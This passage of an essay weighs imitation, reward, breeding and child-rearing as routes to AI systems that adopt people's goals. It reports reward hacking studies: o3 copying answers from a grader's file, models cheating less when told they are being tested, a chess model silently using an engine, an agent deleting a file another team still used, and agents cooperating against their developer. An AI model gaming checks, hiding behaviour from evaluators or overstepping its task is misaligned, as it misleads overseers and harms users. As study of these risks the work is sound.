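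*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares the two kinds of training most directly. Thaman gave 13 models office-like computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. An honest solution takes about eight steps, but in one run o3 finished in two steps by finding a file meant for the grader and copying the answers from it.

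Two of the models came from the company DeepSeek and shared the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from reward. V3 took shortcuts 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. On harder versions of the tasks, the figures rose to 3.9% and 22.3%. Since the two models differ in everything that followed their initial training, Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reward.

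His other results suggest that reward is less to blame. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, although their developer also uses reward in training. On the harder tasks, they took them less than 2% of the time. Better protection of the grader's files and stricter checks cut the average rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. So how much models cheat depends heavily on the rest of their training and on how easy it is to cheat.

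#### Do newer models still do it?

In 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Rates have since fallen for some developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

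One of these scenarios is close to the clothespin test. The user asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. It followed the literal request but missed or ignored a goal that any colleague would have taken for granted.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat. It found no clear trend toward more or less cheating as models became more capable. Cheating differed widely between developers, which suggests that training matters more than capability.

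Low rates may also overstate how well a model behaves if it can tell when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on one task, but OpenAI also lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its safety results for GPT-6 Astra.

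#### Was the goal clear?

Some apparent cheating may come from misunderstanding. In a test of "your ability to play chess", OpenAI's Astra model used a chess program in all 20 of its games and never mentioned it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, points out that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When he added a definition that ruled this out, Astra did not use the program in any of five games. Five games is a small sample, and Astra's silence is evidence against a misunderstanding, because a model that thought the program was allowed would have had no reason to keep quiet about it. Still, the change is large, and a model that cared only about winning would have ignored the definition.

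Stating the goal does not always work. MIRI reports a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Unlike the chess definition, this prompt did not spell out what the designer intended, so the model had to work it out.

#### Rewarding good conduct

The best evidence in favour of reward comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded a model for being honest, admitting uncertainty and accepting correction in realistic conversations written to make this difficult. These conversations were only a small part of its reward training, but the model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model given the same amount of ordinary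 reward training. A model rewarded for good conduct only in conversations about health also cheated and deceived less in other fields.

If reward only taught models to please a particular grader, we would not expect them to improve on tests with different tasks and graders. The 53 tests overlap in what they measure, so they are not 53 separate pieces of evidence, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. The training may have worked because the conversations put the model under pressure to do the wrong thing, which distinguished the intended goal from some of the other goals it could have learned, much as the thrown clothespin does. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, so its success does not show what reward can do alone.

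### Does imitation bring the goal with it?

People who write about what someone does usually say or imply why. If a man in a story drops a clothespin and stretches out his arm, a model can better predict the next sentence by inferring that he wants the clothespin back. A model that imitates enough human text might therefore learn to infer goals without anybody planning it. The poor results of the imitation-trained Minecraft assistant are weak evidence against this, because it was trained on only nine recordings of a person helping.

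Imitation seems to teach something more general than the actions in the examples. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models to copy examples of minor cheating raised their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the habit easier to transfer. Even so, the models had learned something like a mistaken aim, to get the score.

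Human text contains helpers, but also thieves and swindlers, who are often very good at working out what other people want. A model that has learned to continue all their stories has probably learned to infer goals, but imitation alone doesn't determine whether it will act like a helper or a swindler when a man reaches for a clothespin.

Silver and colleagues also argue that an AI can only learn from recordings how to solve problems that somebody in them has largely solved. In their example, a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. This limit matters less for everyday help, where nearly every problem has come up before.

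### What each kind of training adds

Leading models learn from both imitation and reward, and some also learn from written principles about how they should act. The argument therefore applies to them only indirectly, by showing what each kind of training contributes and what it lacks that the others must provide.

Imitation probably supplies most of a model's knowledge of what people want. Reward makes the model good at completing tasks, but Højmark's results suggest that, if nothing counters it, reward can also lead the model to aim at satisfying its grader. Written principles describe the intended goal in situations that neither the examples nor the rewards cover. These principles are instructions in the sense used here. The toddler managed without a rule that people usually want back what they drop but not what they throw away.

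Principles can also fit many goals. The person who wrote the test meant one thing by "your ability to play chess", and the model apparently took it to mean another. A longer text leaves less room for misreading, but no text can cover every case, so a model still needs to infer what its authors meant. Reward might teach it to do that if the training includes enough cases where what the grader will accept differs from what the authors meant.

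### Selection by results made dogs

One objection to this argument is that selecting for results has already produced helpful dogs and toddlers, so it could produce helpful machines too. Natural selection and breeding both work this way. A breeder who keeps the friendliest puppies from each litter knows nothing about what goes on in their heads, yet after thousands of years this process has produced dogs that will let a distressed owner out of a box.

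This reply refutes the claim that selection by results can never produce a helper. But natural selection also illustrates the second premise well. It favours animals that leave more descendants, yet it has produced animals that want food, company and sex, and some that want to give a stranger his clothespin. Toddlers don't help in order to have descendants, and adults who use contraception are trying to avoid pregnancy. Selection produced goals that tended to lead to reproduction in the places where our ancestors lived. We are glad to have many of these goals, but an engineer, unlike natural selection, has an intended goal that training can miss.

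Some writers on AI prefer to compare training with selective breeding, because a breeder has a purpose. Developers choose the texts, tasks and rewards, much as breeders choose animals' living conditions and which traits to keep. Developers also have some advantages. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly towards a better score. A language model can also represent an idea as complicated as "what this person would want if they knew", which no breeder could put into a dog's genes.

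Parts of the comparison with dog breeding are less encouraging. Breeders selected for what they could see, so breeding for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Early breeders also started with wolves, which already lived in groups, formed attachments and could learn to follow a human hand. AI systems share no such history with us. They can learn from an enormous record of human life, which wolves could not, but it is hard to say how far that makes up for the missing history.

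Anyone who reasons from dogs is also reasoning from a rare success, because people have domesticated only a few dozen animal species. Even a domesticated animal may not be helpful, as the cats in the sponge experiment showed.

The power was also one-sided. People decided which dogs ate and which bred, and they could get rid of a dog that turned out badly. Dogs don't know they are in a breeding programme, but Fable 5.2 apparently behaved differently when a prompt mentioned a test. If AI systems became more capable than the people who train them, those people could lose the ability to correct a mistake. It would not be reassuring if a more powerful AI intended to domesticate us, because most domesticated animals are livestock.

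### Raising an AI like a child

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks parents have always had an alignment problem. They have to raise intelligent, independent people who share their values but can change or reject them when the world changes. Caregivers do this by passing on what earlier generations learned while giving children a safe place to experiment. She suggests that if truly autonomous AI ever arrives, we will have to care for it in a similar way and help it form its own goals.

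Gopnik wrote when GPT-3 was an impressive model and thought such machines were still far in the future. Her account of care has held up better than that forecast. Most theories of cooperation describe a bargain in which each side gives something up to get something back. A father looking after a baby makes no such bargain; in her view, he extends his own interests to include the baby's. This is very close to adopting someone else's goal, and because a baby can't say what it wants, he has to work out most of that goal himself.

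Training AI the way parents raise children has an obvious weakness, which is that parents have more to work with. A child is born with a human brain, depends on adults for years, and seems to have a motive for helping that rewards can weaken. Parents can build on that motive, but AI developers are still trying to work out how to give a machine one.

The analogy may be more useful reversed, with the AI as the carer. Unlike the other analogies, it includes someone who can be far more capable than the person in their care and still act for that person's sake. But parents also overrule their children, for example by taking scissors away from them, and most adults would object to an assistant that did the same to them.

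*Alignment is the solution, not the problem*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, proposes that infants treat communication as coming from other minds and have a drive to represent the world as those minds do, and that human intelligence grows out of this. If so, training a single model in isolation may miss something important. But "alignment" here means representing the world in similar ways, which a swindler also needs to do to deceive people.

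### Organic alignment

*Align to flourish*, from the start-up Softmax, defines alignment as sharing fundamental goals. "Organic alignment" happens when individuals who depend on one another adopt the flourishing of their whole group as a common goal. Liver cells and muscle cells do different things, for example, but both serve the body. Softmax sees the same process in animal packs, families and teams. It trains groups of simple agents together in game-like worlds. It hopes to work up to larger groups and more capable agents until they can align with people in the same way.

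Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI obeys rules or a person. It argues that control works well until the person or the rules are wrong, and that this happens more often as the AI becomes cleverer than whoever is in charge. This is a fair warning about plain obedience. But the toddler with the clothespin adopted a goal of the man's without obeying anyone or merging her interests with his, and she could have dropped it the moment he changed his mind. An assistant could do the same without being a mere subordinate or an equal member of a larger whole.

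Softmax's agents also learn by reward, so the argument applies to them. Simulated predators learned to divide a hunt between them without any built-in way to represent what their partners wanted, and a group that flourishes in a game may likewise consist of agents with parallel goals rather than a joint one. Cooperation among agents is also not the same as alignment with people, since even a real joint goal would not have to include people. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents cooperated unasked and against their developer's intentions.

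The comparison with cells is limited because AI systems may not always depend on people. The cells of a body carry nearly identical genes, and a liver cell can't do well for long if the body dies. Softmax makes mutual dependence a condition of organic alignment. People already depend on AI systems for some of their work, and AI systems depend on people for electricity, repairs and new hardware, but a sufficiently capable AI might one day manage these without us. The toddlers and pet dogs in the experiments all relied on people for food and shelter, so we can't infer from their behaviour what a helper does once it no longer needs the people it helps.
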